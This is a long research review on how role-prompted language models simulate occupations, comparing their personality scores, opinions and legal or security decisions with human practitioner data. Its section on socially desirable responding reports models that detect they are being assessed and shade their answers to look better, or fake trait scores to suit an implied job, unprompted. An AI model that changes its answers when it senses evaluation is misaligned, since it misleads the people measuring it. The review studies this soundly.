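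With no personality specified, the salesperson and the customer both seemed more conscientious and less open than the chat partner. The role accounted for 42% of the variation in openness, compared with 25% for an instruction to be open. For neuroticism, the role accounted for 3% and the personality prompt for 93%. The salesperson role also made characters with different personality prompts more alike, except when the prompt called for neuroticism.

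These results show that a role can change how a model comes across even when the prompt mentions no traits. They don't show that GPT-5.2 has an archetype of salespeople, because playing the customer shifted the model in the same direction as playing the salesperson, even though the two have opposite parts in the transaction. The most likely cause is the setting, since a conversation about buying a television gives the model less room to show imagination than an open-ended chat. To isolate the effect of occupation, a study could have a salesperson and a nurse discuss the same subject.

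Nagao and colleagues did not compare the dialogues with those of human salespeople, or the ratings with human judgments. When a second model rated the English dialogues, its scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether simulated salespeople are too agreeable. That question matters because real sales managers are among the least agreeable groups in the Estonian data.

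### Why a large effect of occupation can mislead

The 42% for openness can't be compared directly with the 7% that occupation explained among Estonian adults, because the percentage also depends on how much people in the same job differ. In the dialogues, repeated runs of one model under the same instructions take the place of those people, and they may vary much less. The sixfold gap therefore doesn't show that the model exaggerates differences between roles by that much.

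A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model reproduces the Estonian occupational means for openness perfectly, but its simulated workers have a standard deviation of only 3 T-score points within each occupation. The variance between occupations is still 7, but the variance within them falls from 93 to 9, and occupation then explains

7 / (7 + 9) = 44%

The share has risen from 7% to 44% with no exaggeration at all. Loss of variety alone can produce it.

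The same caution applies to *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), which does have a human baseline, although its models judged someone else and did not play a role. In an earlier experiment, 604 people judged a fictional "Person X" in scenarios involving a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker. The profession explained about 1% of the variation in their judgments, an effect that was not statistically significant. It explained 23% of the variation for GPT-4o and 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

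Part of that gap could come from the models' repeated answers being too similar. The two models also differed in which profession drew the most condemnation, so they can't both have been exaggerating the same real difference. The result is good evidence that these models reacted to job titles in a way that people did not, but it is much less clear whether that reaction exaggerated a real difference.

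### A map of 234 occupations

*Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026), a study of values, covers the widest range of occupations. It assigned 234 of them to five open models: Llama 3.3, Llama 4, Gemma 3 and two sizes of GPT-OSS. A typical prompt described the model as "an average human being working as an accountant". The model then answered ten questions from large international surveys on topics such as happiness, trust, religion and national pride.

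The researchers used the answers to place each occupation on an existing map of cultural values, which is based on human respondents from many countries. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular values. Most simulated occupations fell in a fairly small area on the self-expression side, close to the countries of Protestant Europe.

Within that area, positions varied by job title. Models prompted as designers, counsellors and social workers were furthest toward self-expression, while those prompted as auditors, insurers and cybersecurity analysts were more secular. The pastor role moved answers strongly toward traditional values. The police officer, prison officer, prosecutor and judge roles moved them away from the main cluster toward the centre of the map.

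This pattern resembles a strong shared character with smaller occupational differences added, but two of the quantities needed to identify a caricature are missing. Eren and colleagues have no survey answers from real accountants or pastors, and they warn against treating the map as a measure of real professions' values. The clustering near Protestant Europe could be idealisation, but the models may instead have answered as if the average accountant lives in a Western country, in which case the answers reflect the assumed nationality more than the profession.

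Some placements are worth checking properly. For example, the models grouped judges with police and prison officers, but Estonian judges were among the people least inclined to be tough on crime. The two studies asked different questions, so this is only a hint that the models portray judges inaccurately. Eren and colleagues also used ChatGPT to compile the list of occupations and sort them into fields, which may build a language model's assumptions into the comparison between fields.

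### The study that would measure exaggeration

To measure exaggeration properly, a study would have to give models many occupations and compare their answers with published norms for the same occupations. Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no such study, but one may exist in the psychological or medical literature, which the searches did not cover.

Using the Estonian data, researchers could give a model the same 60 Big Five items under each of the 263 job titles and again with no role. The answers without a role would show the model's usual character, and the answers under the job titles would supply the data for fitting the equation in the first section. To measure variety within occupations too, researchers would have to simulate many individuals in each one and keep all of their answers.

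The number of occupations matters a great deal. If s_e is the typical size of the model's mistaken stereotypes, s_h the standard deviation of the real occupational means and n the number of occupations, the uncertainty (standard error) of the estimated slope b is roughly

s_e / (s_h · √n)

For agreeableness, s_h is about 1.4 points. Suppose the model's stereotypes are typically wrong by 3 points. With six occupations, as in the study by Reusens and colleagues, the uncertainty in the slope would be about 0.9. Researchers could not then reliably distinguish an accurate model, which has a slope of 1, from one that doubles every real difference. With 263 occupations, the uncertainty would fall to about 0.13.

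## Do role-prompted models judge and decide as practitioners do?

A model answering a personality questionnaire describes a character. Practitioners also differ from other people in their opinions about their work and in the decisions they make, and researchers have collected real practitioners' answers on these more often than on personality. The best comparisons cover teachers, judges and security analysts. There is less evidence on therapists and national-security experts.

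### What teachers think of AI

The largest human baseline comes from the OECD's Teaching and Learning International Survey, which asked 278,383 teachers in 55 countries and territories how far they agreed with ten statements about AI in education. Five described benefits, such as help with lesson plans, and five described risks, such as students passing off others' work as their own. Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and averaging each set of five gives a benefit score and a risk score.

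Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2026), in *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries*, put the same statements to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Grok 4 Fast. They tested each model with a high level of reasoning (working through a question in text before answering) and with little or none. The basic role prompt described "a primary or secondary school teacher", and a second version added the teacher's country.

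With the basic prompt, every model rated the benefits close to or above the average of the most enthusiastic country. Most also rated the risks too high, and GPT-5.2's risk score exceeded the most worried country's. The simulated teacher therefore expected both large benefits and large risks, a combination that no country in the survey showed. Teachers in Vietnam and Uzbekistan saw large benefits and small risks, while those in France and most Nordic countries saw the reverse. Teachers in the United States and Australia were fairly high on both, but not as high as the models.

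The table gives the average distance, in scale points, between the model's and the teachers' scores across the 55 countries when the prompt named the country.

| Model | Benefits, little or no reasoning | Benefits, high reasoning | Risks, little or no reasoning | Risks, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
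| GPT-5.2 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

A distance of 0.38 is about an eighth of the length of the scale. Not all of that distance is overstatement, because a model that gave every country the worldwide average would still be off by the amount each country differs from it.

Naming the country helped little. It reduced Gemini's distance on benefits from 0.82 to 0.70 without reasoning and from 0.56 to 0.50 with it. But with high reasoning, Claude's distance on benefits rose from 0.33 to 0.38, and Grok's on risks rose from 0.21 to 0.30. Most models gave nearly the same answers as they had for a teacher of no particular country, so they understated the real differences between countries. Gemini was the exception on benefits. Its scores were too high, but they put the countries in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, while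 no other model exceeded 0.31.

More reasoning didn't reliably help either. It moved Gemini closer to teachers on benefits but further from them on risks, made Grok worse on both, and left Claude and GPT-5.2 about the same.

If we replace professions with countries in the equation from the first section, most of these models have a positive shift a and a slope b near zero. The low slope means they understate differences between countries rather than exaggerate them. The study tested only teachers, so it can't show whether the same models would exaggerate the difference between teachers and nurses.

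It also doesn't establish what causes the shift. Agreeing with any of the ten statements raises a score, so a general tendency to agree would inflate both the benefit and risk scores. Like the educator-role study, this one has no control without the teaching role. The teachers answered in their own languages, but the prompts were in English, which may have weakened the effect of naming a country.

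The answers hardly varied. With the basic prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning level answered at least seven of the ten statements identically in all ten runs. Anyone who treated those runs as ten respondents would conclude that teachers almost all agree, though repeating one generic prompt is a poor way to simulate ten different teachers.

### A war crimes appeal

Unlike an answer to an opinion survey, a judge's decision can follow the law or depart from it. The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn studied what influences judges' decisions in an experiment with 31 US federal judges. Each played an appeal judge at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and decided whether to uphold a conviction for aiding war crimes. The defendant had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether his help had to be "specifically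 directed" at the crimes.

The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one that supported overturning it. The defendant was either a man who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or one who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent was legally relevant, though not binding, while the defendant's later conduct was supposed to be irrelevant. Spamann and Klöhn later repeated the experiment with 91 law students.

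In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the case to GPT-4o with a role prompt that began "You are an appeals judge". They ran each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows their regression estimates of how much each factor changed the share of decisions that upheld the conviction.

| Who decided | Precedent favours overturning | Defendant is unsympathetic |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | +15 points | +35 points |
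| Law students | −32 points | +1 point |
| GPT-4o | −22 points | −6 points |

The judges' decisions went against the precedent by 15 points, but with so few judges that could easily be chance. They also treated the unsympathetic defendant more harshly, and that effect was statistically significant. GPT-4o resembled the students on both factors. It differed most from the judges when the precedent supported convicting a sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o upheld that conviction all 25 times, while the judges upheld it only 40% of the time.

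However, GPT-4o did not always follow precedent. It still upheld about 76% of convictions when the precedent favoured overturning them, while the students upheld about 60%. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o is biased toward upholding, since real appeal courts uphold most of the decisions they review.

GPT-4o's written reasons were more uniformly legal than the judges'. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations and the statute in 76%, while the judges did so in 61% and 34%. Some of that gap arises because the judges wrote less, averaging 93 words to GPT-4o's 145. No human or model in any group gave sympathy as a reason.

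### Attempts to make the model less strict

Posner and Saran tried several ways to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, and it predicted that 18 would uphold the conviction in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth. They then told it that real judges often consider sympathy and that it should too. GPT-4o mentioned the defendant's good deeds in its explanations but dismissed them. Its decisions moved slightly closer to the judges' overall, but only because the precedent no longer had a clear effect.

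The researchers also gave GPT-4o a classic essay by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges with different philosophies disagree about a case, and asked how each would rule in the war crimes appeal. It predicted two votes to uphold, two to overturn and one abstention. But when told to decide the appeal itself using one of those philosophies, it upheld the conviction every time. As a "legal realist", a judge who weighs the consequences of a ruling as well as the rules, it cited those consequences to defend the result that the precedent already supported. GPT-4o could predict that judges would disagree, but the role prompts did not produce that disagreement in its own decisions.

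The defendant's sympathetic portrayal affected GPT-4o's decisions under only one prompt, which asked it to evaluate the conviction as a legal scholar instead of a judge. By Posner and Saran's description, GPT-4o was then more likely to approve the sympathetic defendant's conviction, the opposite of the human judges, who had been more lenient to him. Posner and Saran nevertheless present the result as a step toward the human judges.

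They also reran the original experiment 14 times, using seven models at various temperature settings. In 12 of these runs, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges', but the size of the gaps varied widely. GPT-4o's rates of upholding the conviction had differed from the students' by 11 percentage points on average and from the judges' by 21. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gaps were 33 and about 60 points. The newer models almost always upheld the conviction when precedent supported it, so gaps that large imply that Gemini 3 Pro almost always overturned it when precedent did not, following precedent much more strictly than the students did.

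The exceptions were GPT-4.1, which came closer to the judges, and Llama 4 Scout, which was closer to the students overall but favoured the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that some newer models responded to sympathy because they received the full case, whereas GPT-4o relied on summaries. That explanation is doubtful because the details about the defendant's character were in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. It received summaries only of the trial judgment and the precedent.

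### A car crash and a damages cap

Most judges rarely handle war crimes appeals, so in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) turned to a more ordinary dispute that Spamann and Daniel Klerman had tested on 61 US federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a crash while a friend is driving. Her damages for pain and similar losses come to $750,000. Nebraska law lets her recover the full amount, while Kansas law, as the case presents it, limits these damages to $250,000. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

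Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming's firm rule is to use the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota's looser standard is to use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters interpreted as the state where both people lived at the time. They also varied the place of the accident and which of the two people seemed more deserving.

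GPT-5, in the role of a federal district judge, chose the answer the experimenters considered correct in all 200 runs. The human judges did so 52% of the time, in 10 of 13 cases under Wyoming's rule and 22 of 48 under South Dakota's standard.

Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or on the 61 judges in this case. The 31 judges in the war crimes case had favored the sympathetic party, but since that preference did not reappear here, it is risky to treat it as a fixed trait of the profession. The more consistent difference is that the leading models apply the legal materials more uniformly than the judges do.

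Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5 by following the law 100% of the time. Other models followed it less often, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92%, GPT-4o at 90%, o4-mini at 79%, Llama 4 Maverick at 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 at 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it applied the law of the shared home state every time, which is right in South Dakota and wrong in Wyoming.

Some of the weaker models also made mistakes more like those of judges. When the South Dakota standard pointed to Kansas and GPT-4o chose Nebraska, 12 of its 21 explanations relied on where the people lived after the accident instead of at the time. Nine of the 17 judges who chose Nebraska made the same mistake. GPT-4o and both Llama models also shared the judges' apparent reluctance to apply the damages cap. GPT-5 showed neither, so at least in this case, a more capable model simulated a judge less realistically.

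### Who judged better?

Many readers of *Judge AI* concluded that the model was the better judge, and the judges' own answers give some support to that view. Three of the 31 judges in the war crimes case reached a decision that contradicted their written reasoning, and GPT-4o never did. Posner and Saran discuss an older study of bail decisions in New York, which found that a statistical model could have reduced jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. The model predicted the risk that a defendant would flee, which is what the law told judges to consider, while many judges also weighed other things.

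Posner and Saran reject this conclusion, mainly because GPT-4o decided like the students. If it was the better judge, they argue, then law students must be better judges than experienced professionals. Posner repeated the point in a lecture in April 2026, asking "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

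The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a novice can answer one legal question correctly without being able to do the rest of a judge's job. A medical student can likewise sometimes make a diagnosis that a tired consultant misses. GPT-4o also argued differently from the students. It never discussed the policy effects of its decision, whereas the students did so in 63% of their explanations.

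A better objection, raised by Posner and Saran, is that South Dakota's standard may allow more than one correct answer in the car crash case. Judges must consider where the injury and the conduct took place, where the people lived and where their relationship was centred. One judge chose Kansas because the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there. On this reading, the judge used the discretion the law allows rather than making an error, and the real gap between judges and models is smaller than the one between 52% and 100%.

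Some judges may also have wanted the injured woman to receive full compensation. The judges chose Nebraska law, which has no cap, 69% of the time, although it was the expected answer in only 54% of their cases. Courts in 14 US states have struck down such caps, so this preference would not be unusual. But the pattern was not statistically significant, and confusion about where the people lived explains many of the decisions. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so they may have made more mistakes than they would in court.

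The model did not decide as the judges did, whichever side of the dispute is right. The dispute bears on whether that gap should be closed.

### Security analysts

Security analysts watch an organisation's computer networks for signs of attack. They are hard to survey because they are busy and often bound by confidentiality, so simulated analysts are tempting. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested six models against three sets of human data in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*. The models were old or small for 2026 and included GPT-4o, GPT-4 and a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama.

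In the most direct comparison, six practitioners answered a survey about AI in their work, and each model answered as six simulated experts with matching backgrounds. The models agreed little with the practitioners, and most similarity scores were zero. But the practitioners also disagreed widely among themselves, which limits how closely any simulation could be expected to match them. Six people are too few to establish how varied the profession is.

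A larger test used an earlier study of how 20 practitioners dealt with security alarms. Here the models had to produce the answers of a whole group. Their distributions resembled the human ones on a measure of overall shape but did badly on another, the chi-square divergence:

χ² = Σ (p_i − q_i)² / q_i

In this formula, p_i is the share of simulated experts who choose option i, and q_i is the share of real ones. Dividing by q_i makes errors on rare answers count more. If 50% of practitioners and 42% of simulated experts choose an option, the error adds 0.013 to the total. If 2% of practitioners and 10% of simulated experts choose it, the same 8-point error adds 0.32, 25 times as much. The models did poorly on this measure because they gave rare answers too much weight. With only 20 practitioners, though, one person's answer is worth 5 percentage points, so the human shares for rare options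 are very uncertain.

The third comparison used annual surveys by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, from 2017 to 2025, except 2020. The models' answers matched the published percentages poorly in every year and didn't follow changes in practitioners' answers over time. The models did no better on surveys from before their training cutoff than on later ones. Of the three comparisons, this one gives the strongest evidence that the simulated analysts answered differently from real ones, because it doesn't depend on a handful of people.

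Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that the models reduced the variance among experts and drew their answers toward the middle of the scale. Their evidence for the second claim is mainly qualitative. They read the answers and found that the models favoured moderate responses and generic best practice even when the prompts described quite different experts. The 20-practitioner comparison complicates the first claim, because giving rare answers too much weight makes a group look more varied. The models may have produced individuals who were too alike while also misjudging how opinions spread across a group, which is a separate task.

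### Therapists and war games

*Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) compared a model with human counsellors over whole conversations rather than isolated answers. Researchers instructed the model to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. They had it write the counsellor's replies to the client's side of publicly available sessions with peer counsellors. Three clinical psychologists evaluated the results. The human counsellors built rapport through small talk and stories about themselves, which often made the sessions less structured and focused.

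That would be a fault by the standards of a therapy manual, but a realistic simulation would have to include it. The comparison is limited because peer counsellors are not licensed therapists, and because the client's lines came from an existing session, so the client could not react to anything the model wrote.

In *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (2024), the model therapists came closer to caricature. They wrote more about emotions than human therapists did, especially positive ones, and overused phrases such as "That is really tough". Human therapists in good sessions more often helped clients explore negative feelings and used words such as "what" and "if" more. Simulated clients gave the models high scores for session outcome, slightly below those of human therapists in high-quality sessions, but real clients might tire of stock sympathy sooner.

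These studies also show that a profession may need more than one baseline. *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (2024) compared high- and low-quality human sessions of one kind of therapy. When clients shared negative emotions, therapists in the high-quality sessions were 15.9% more likely to reflect those emotions back. They also spent less time on solving problems. A model that differs from the average therapist could therefore resemble a good therapist or a bad one, and comparing it only with the average would not show which.

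*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared national-security experts with language models in a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and reports differences in their behaviour. Acting as advisers to the US president, the players recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded to a second stage of events. People and models received the same briefing and list of options, which makes their choices easy to compare. But the human baseline also comes from role-play, because the experts were acting as officials in an imagined crisis. US judges who imagine themselves on an international tribunal are also role-playing, though to a lesser degree.

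### Extreme decisions and moderate opinions

These results seem to conflict. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro applied the law more consistently than any group of judges did, and the simulated teachers scored near or beyond the most extreme countries, but the simulated security analysts tended toward moderate answers.

Part of the conflict may come from the form of the question. Suppose a model always gives the most common answer among practitioners. If 60% of judges would uphold a conviction, the model upholds it 100% of the time and looks extreme. If the most common answer on a five-point scale is 3, the model always answers 3 and looks moderate. In both cases the model shows none of the variation among practitioners, and whether it looks extreme or moderate depends only on where the most common answer lies.

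That can't be the whole explanation, because the models often settled on an answer that most practitioners did not give. In the South Dakota cases where both people lived in Kansas, 17 of the 23 judges chose Nebraska law, while GPT-5 chose Kansas law all 50 times.

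## How much of the caricature comes from the way it is measured?

Suppose a language model has no particular stereotype of teachers but chooses the more admirable answer to every personality item, and researchers keep only its most frequent answer to each. Every teacher it simulates will seem honest, calm and conscientious, and all of them will have identical scores. Jiang and colleagues found similar results in their educator-role study, so the questionnaire and its scoring could have produced much of the caricature by themselves.

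### Scoring that removes variety

Suppose 55% of practitioners agree with an item, and a model has learned this proportion perfectly. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its most probable answer, so it agrees every time. If agreeing counts as 1 and disagreeing as 0, the standard deviation is about 0.50 among real practitioners and 0 among simulated ones.

Asking a model the same question ten times and keeping the most frequent answer changes nothing at temperature 0, because all ten answers are normally the same. At higher temperatures, it overstates how often the model gives its more likely answer, though less than temperature 0 does. If each answer has a 55% chance of being "agree", the most frequent of ten will be "agree" about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. If the chance is 70%, the figure rises to about 90%.

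This kind of scoring can also distort the differences between professions. Suppose 55% of nurses and 45% of engineers agree with an item. Keeping only the most likely answer turns a gap of 10 percentage points into one of 100. If the true figures are 55% and 75%, the gap disappears, because both professions are scored as agreeing every time. Differences between countries may have disappeared in the same way in the OECD comparison, where most models gave nearly the same answers for teachers in every country. A model that always gives the most common answer can't show that more teachers give that answer in one country than in another.

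Describing individuals in more detail solves only part of the problem. If a model gives its best guess for each person, and those guesses correlate with the people's real answers at r, then even ideal guesses have a standard deviation of only

SD of guesses = r · SD of real answers

With a correlation of 0.3, the guesses have less than a third of the real spread.

de Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024), in *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*, had GPT-4 write 2,000 short descriptions of people, most with an occupation. GPT-4 Turbo then rated each person on ten Big Five items at temperature 0, and the researchers averaged ten runs. The average for "does a thorough job" was 4.89 out of 5, with a standard deviation of only 0.23. For "has an active imagination" the standard deviation was 0.74, perhaps because the descriptions gave more clues about imagination than about thoroughness.

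Best guesses can explain a narrow spread but not an average of 4.89, because ideal guesses would have the same average as the real answers. Across the ten items, the averages correlated at 0.93 with those from a human study but were more extreme. Some of that extremity may come from the descriptions, since GPT-4 invented people who were "always eager to learn something new".

A job title gives a model even less information. In *Not Yet*, Wang, Zou and colleagues tried simple prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 at temperature 0, including the title of a job the person was applying for. Most of the models gave similar answers whatever persona they were given, so the researchers switched to richer descriptions. They report this as an early observation, without figures.

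### Choosing the admirable answer

Social desirability bias, the habit of choosing the answer that looks best, could explain why the simulated teachers were so honest, which scoring rules can't. The best-known test of this bias in language models is *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024), later published in PNAS Nexus. Salecha and colleagues gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire without assigning a role and varied the number of items in each prompt from 1 to 20. Each prompt started a new session, so a model that saw only one item had little evidence that it was taking a personality test.

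The table shows GPT-4's average scores on the five-point scale.

| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Every trait score moved in the admired direction, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations, or 12 T-score points. Putting more questions in the prompt changed GPT-4's agreeableness score by nearly twice the gap between the ten most and ten least agreeable occupations in the Estonian data, which was 6.3 points.

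All the other models shifted in the same direction. When the number of items per prompt rose from 1 to 10, the average shift was 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. Salecha and colleagues think the models detect that someone is evaluating them. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey more than 90% of the time when shown five random items. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey shifted its answers to single items about as much as asking five items at once.

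The study also tested whether the models were simply agreeing with more statements. If they were, wording every item in reverse should have reversed the shift. GPT-4 still moved in the desirable direction, but by 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 1.15 when every item was positively worded. If the effects of desirable answering and agreement add together, desirable answering accounts for about 0.85 standard deviations, the midpoint of those results. Agreement adds about 0.3 when items are positively worded and subtracts about 0.3 when they are reversed. This split is rough because reversing an item with a negation can also make it harder to interpret.

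In the teacher study, Jiang and colleagues presented one item at a time, the format in which GPT-4 showed the least bias. But their prompt asked the model to compare each description with its own personality. This revealed the purpose of the test, so the format only partly protected against the bias.

The models in that experiment are now very old, but later ones can shift their answers in the same way. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles, answering as each person once honestly and once to make the best possible impression.

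In one format, the models rated each statement on a seven-point scale. In the other, they chose which of two statements fitted better. The paired statements described different traits but were almost equally desirable, so neither was obviously the better-looking answer. All 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly in the admired direction on the ratings, but only 4 did on the matched pairs.

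The effect size was the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts across the 50 people. A small shift can therefore look large if it is the same for everyone, and the figures aren't comparable with Salecha and colleagues' shifts, which are measured in T-scores. The models were also instructed to impress, so the study shows how much idealisation rating scales allow, not how much occurs under a plain role prompt. Matched pairs recovered the assigned personalities somewhat less accurately, although most correlations stayed above 0.50.

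### Agreeing and preferring a position

A tendency to agree with every item is a weaker explanation for the simulated teachers' high honesty-humility scores. Some items are reverse-worded, so a model that agreed with everything would score close to 3, the middle of the scale, but the simulated teachers averaged 5.09. The tendency to agree remains a possible reason for the high scores in the OECD survey.

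Acquiescence bias, the tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the question, is less consistent in models than in people. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the human effect, but in its own test of 37,975 question variations, the models leaned toward "no" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favor "yes" and others "no". Researchers who test only one model may therefore mistake its general lean toward one answer for an opinion about a profession.

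A model can also favour an option because of where it appears in the list. If it tends to choose the last option and the scale ends with "strongly agree", its answers look like agreement. These answers don't depend on the content of the item, so they also hide real differences between roles. Presenting the scale in both directions and averaging the results removes much of this bias.

### Answering like a job applicant

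The tendencies to give socially desirable answers and to agree with statements would affect every profession in much the same way, so they can't easily explain why a simulated nurse would be much gentler than a simulated executive. But a model might read "you are a nurse" as "give the answers of an ideal candidate for a nursing job", which could make its answers exaggerated.

Language models can fake the best answers for a job when told to. According to HR Reporter's *Do hiring managers have to worry about faked personality tests?*, Jane Phillips and Chet Robie told models to do this for given job descriptions and compared them with students given the same task. The test publisher Hogrefe, which has a commercial interest in the subject, calls the results initial evidence that AI can sometimes outperform human fakers.

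A newer experiment, *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026), shows that models can fake their answers without being told to. It measured Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy in seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. It tested each trait with about 1,000 everyday scenarios, each with four possible responses, two of which expressed the trait. In the baseline condition, the models were promised that their answers were private.

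Most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism, and all seven scored lower on psychopathy, when the prompt described an assessment for a job at a psychological treatment centre. Most scored higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism when it described a senior leadership job involving decisions that would hurt employees. Neither prompt included instructions on how to answer. An explicit instruction to appear ruthless had a far larger effect, raising both scores by more than 70 percentage points in most models.

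A general preference for admirable answers can't explain the leadership result, because the models adjusted their answers to what the job seemed to require. Those requirements are a poor guide to the people who do the job. In the Estonian data, people whose jobs called for more concern for others were hardly more agreeable than anyone else. A model that answers as the ideal candidate would therefore turn small differences between professions into large ones.

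However, these prompts described a hiring assessment, while an ordinary role prompt says the model already has the job. A direct test would compare a model's answers under "you are a nurse", "you are applying to be a nurse", and "you are an average nurse, and your answers are anonymous". *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever* suggests a way to score them. In that study, people pretended to apply for three jobs, including security guard and software developer, and the researchers correlated each person's answers with the ideal profile for the job. The same method could show whether a model's answers as a nurse correlate more strongly with the ideal profile or with that of real nurses.

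### Do the answers predict behaviour?

Even a distorted questionnaire might be useful if its scores predicted how a model acts. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared self-reported traits with behaviour in 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B. In one task, a model chose how many cards to turn over, at the risk of a penalty. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw a user's conflicting opinion, to test whether it would change its answer. Other tasks measured social bias and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

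*The Personality Illusion* found that only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that human research predicts, where chance would give 50%. When all links are counted, significant or not, the larger models did somewhat better, with 64% in the human direction for Claude 3.7, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only Qwen3-235B's share was clearly above chance.

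That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because each model's traits varied only across three default prompts, three temperatures and repeated runs. Much of that variation may be noise, which wouldn't predict anything. The experiment with assigned personalities is more convincing because it deliberately created large differences. Prompting the models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness, but had little or no consistent effect on whether they gave in to the user. But an agreeable person can hold firm on a moral question, so other behaviour might have shown a clearer effect.

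Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used a task closer to everyday conversation. They took 104 real questions and dilemmas, each with five possible responses. In earlier research, 681 people had said how similar the responses were to their own thinking, which showed which traits and values each response expressed. For eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, the researchers calculated how likely the model was to write each response. If P(r | s) is the probability of response r in scenario s, the score for a trait is

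score = average over scenarios of [average of log P(r | s) over the responses expressing the trait]

Researchers ranked the models' traits in two ways, by their questionnaire answers and by the probabilities they gave to different responses. A long and a short Big Five questionnaire produced similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.77. The rankings from response probabilities had a correlation of only 0.26 with the long questionnaire and 0.11 with the short one. For values, the correlation between the two methods was about 0.3. The two methods are related in people, whose questionnaire scores did predict which responses they identified with.

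The wording of questionnaires may explain part of the gap. An item such as "has a forgiving nature" makes it obvious which trait is being measured. The models usually recognised the trait in such items, but almost never in the everyday responses. Song and colleagues rewrote the items to be less obvious, so that "is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others run out of things to say. With the rewritten items, answers about the same Big Five trait became less consistent in all eight models.

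The study also told seven of the models to answer as members of demographic groups, such as women, people over 80 or people on the political right. On the questionnaires, the models' values generally moved in the same direction as those of real groups, but the shifts were 3 to 3.5 times as large, which is exaggeration in the sense used here. In the response probabilities, the shifts had no overall relation to the pattern in real groups.

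This is the best evidence that a questionnaire can make a role look exaggerated when everyday text does not. It needs some caution because the researchers measured each shift relative to how widely the ten values differed in a starting profile, so a model with a flat starting profile would seem to shift more. The responses were also written in advance, and nobody has shown that job titles have the same effect as age or politics.

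### Situational judgment tests

A situational judgment test describes a realistic work problem and offers several reasonable actions. It is less transparent than a personality item, and no option is obviously the admirable one. *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for simulated police officers. Experts wrote 20 scenarios with six actions each, one for every HEXACO trait, and a language model generated many variations. The officers had detailed biographies and were based on types such as the problem solver or the avoider.

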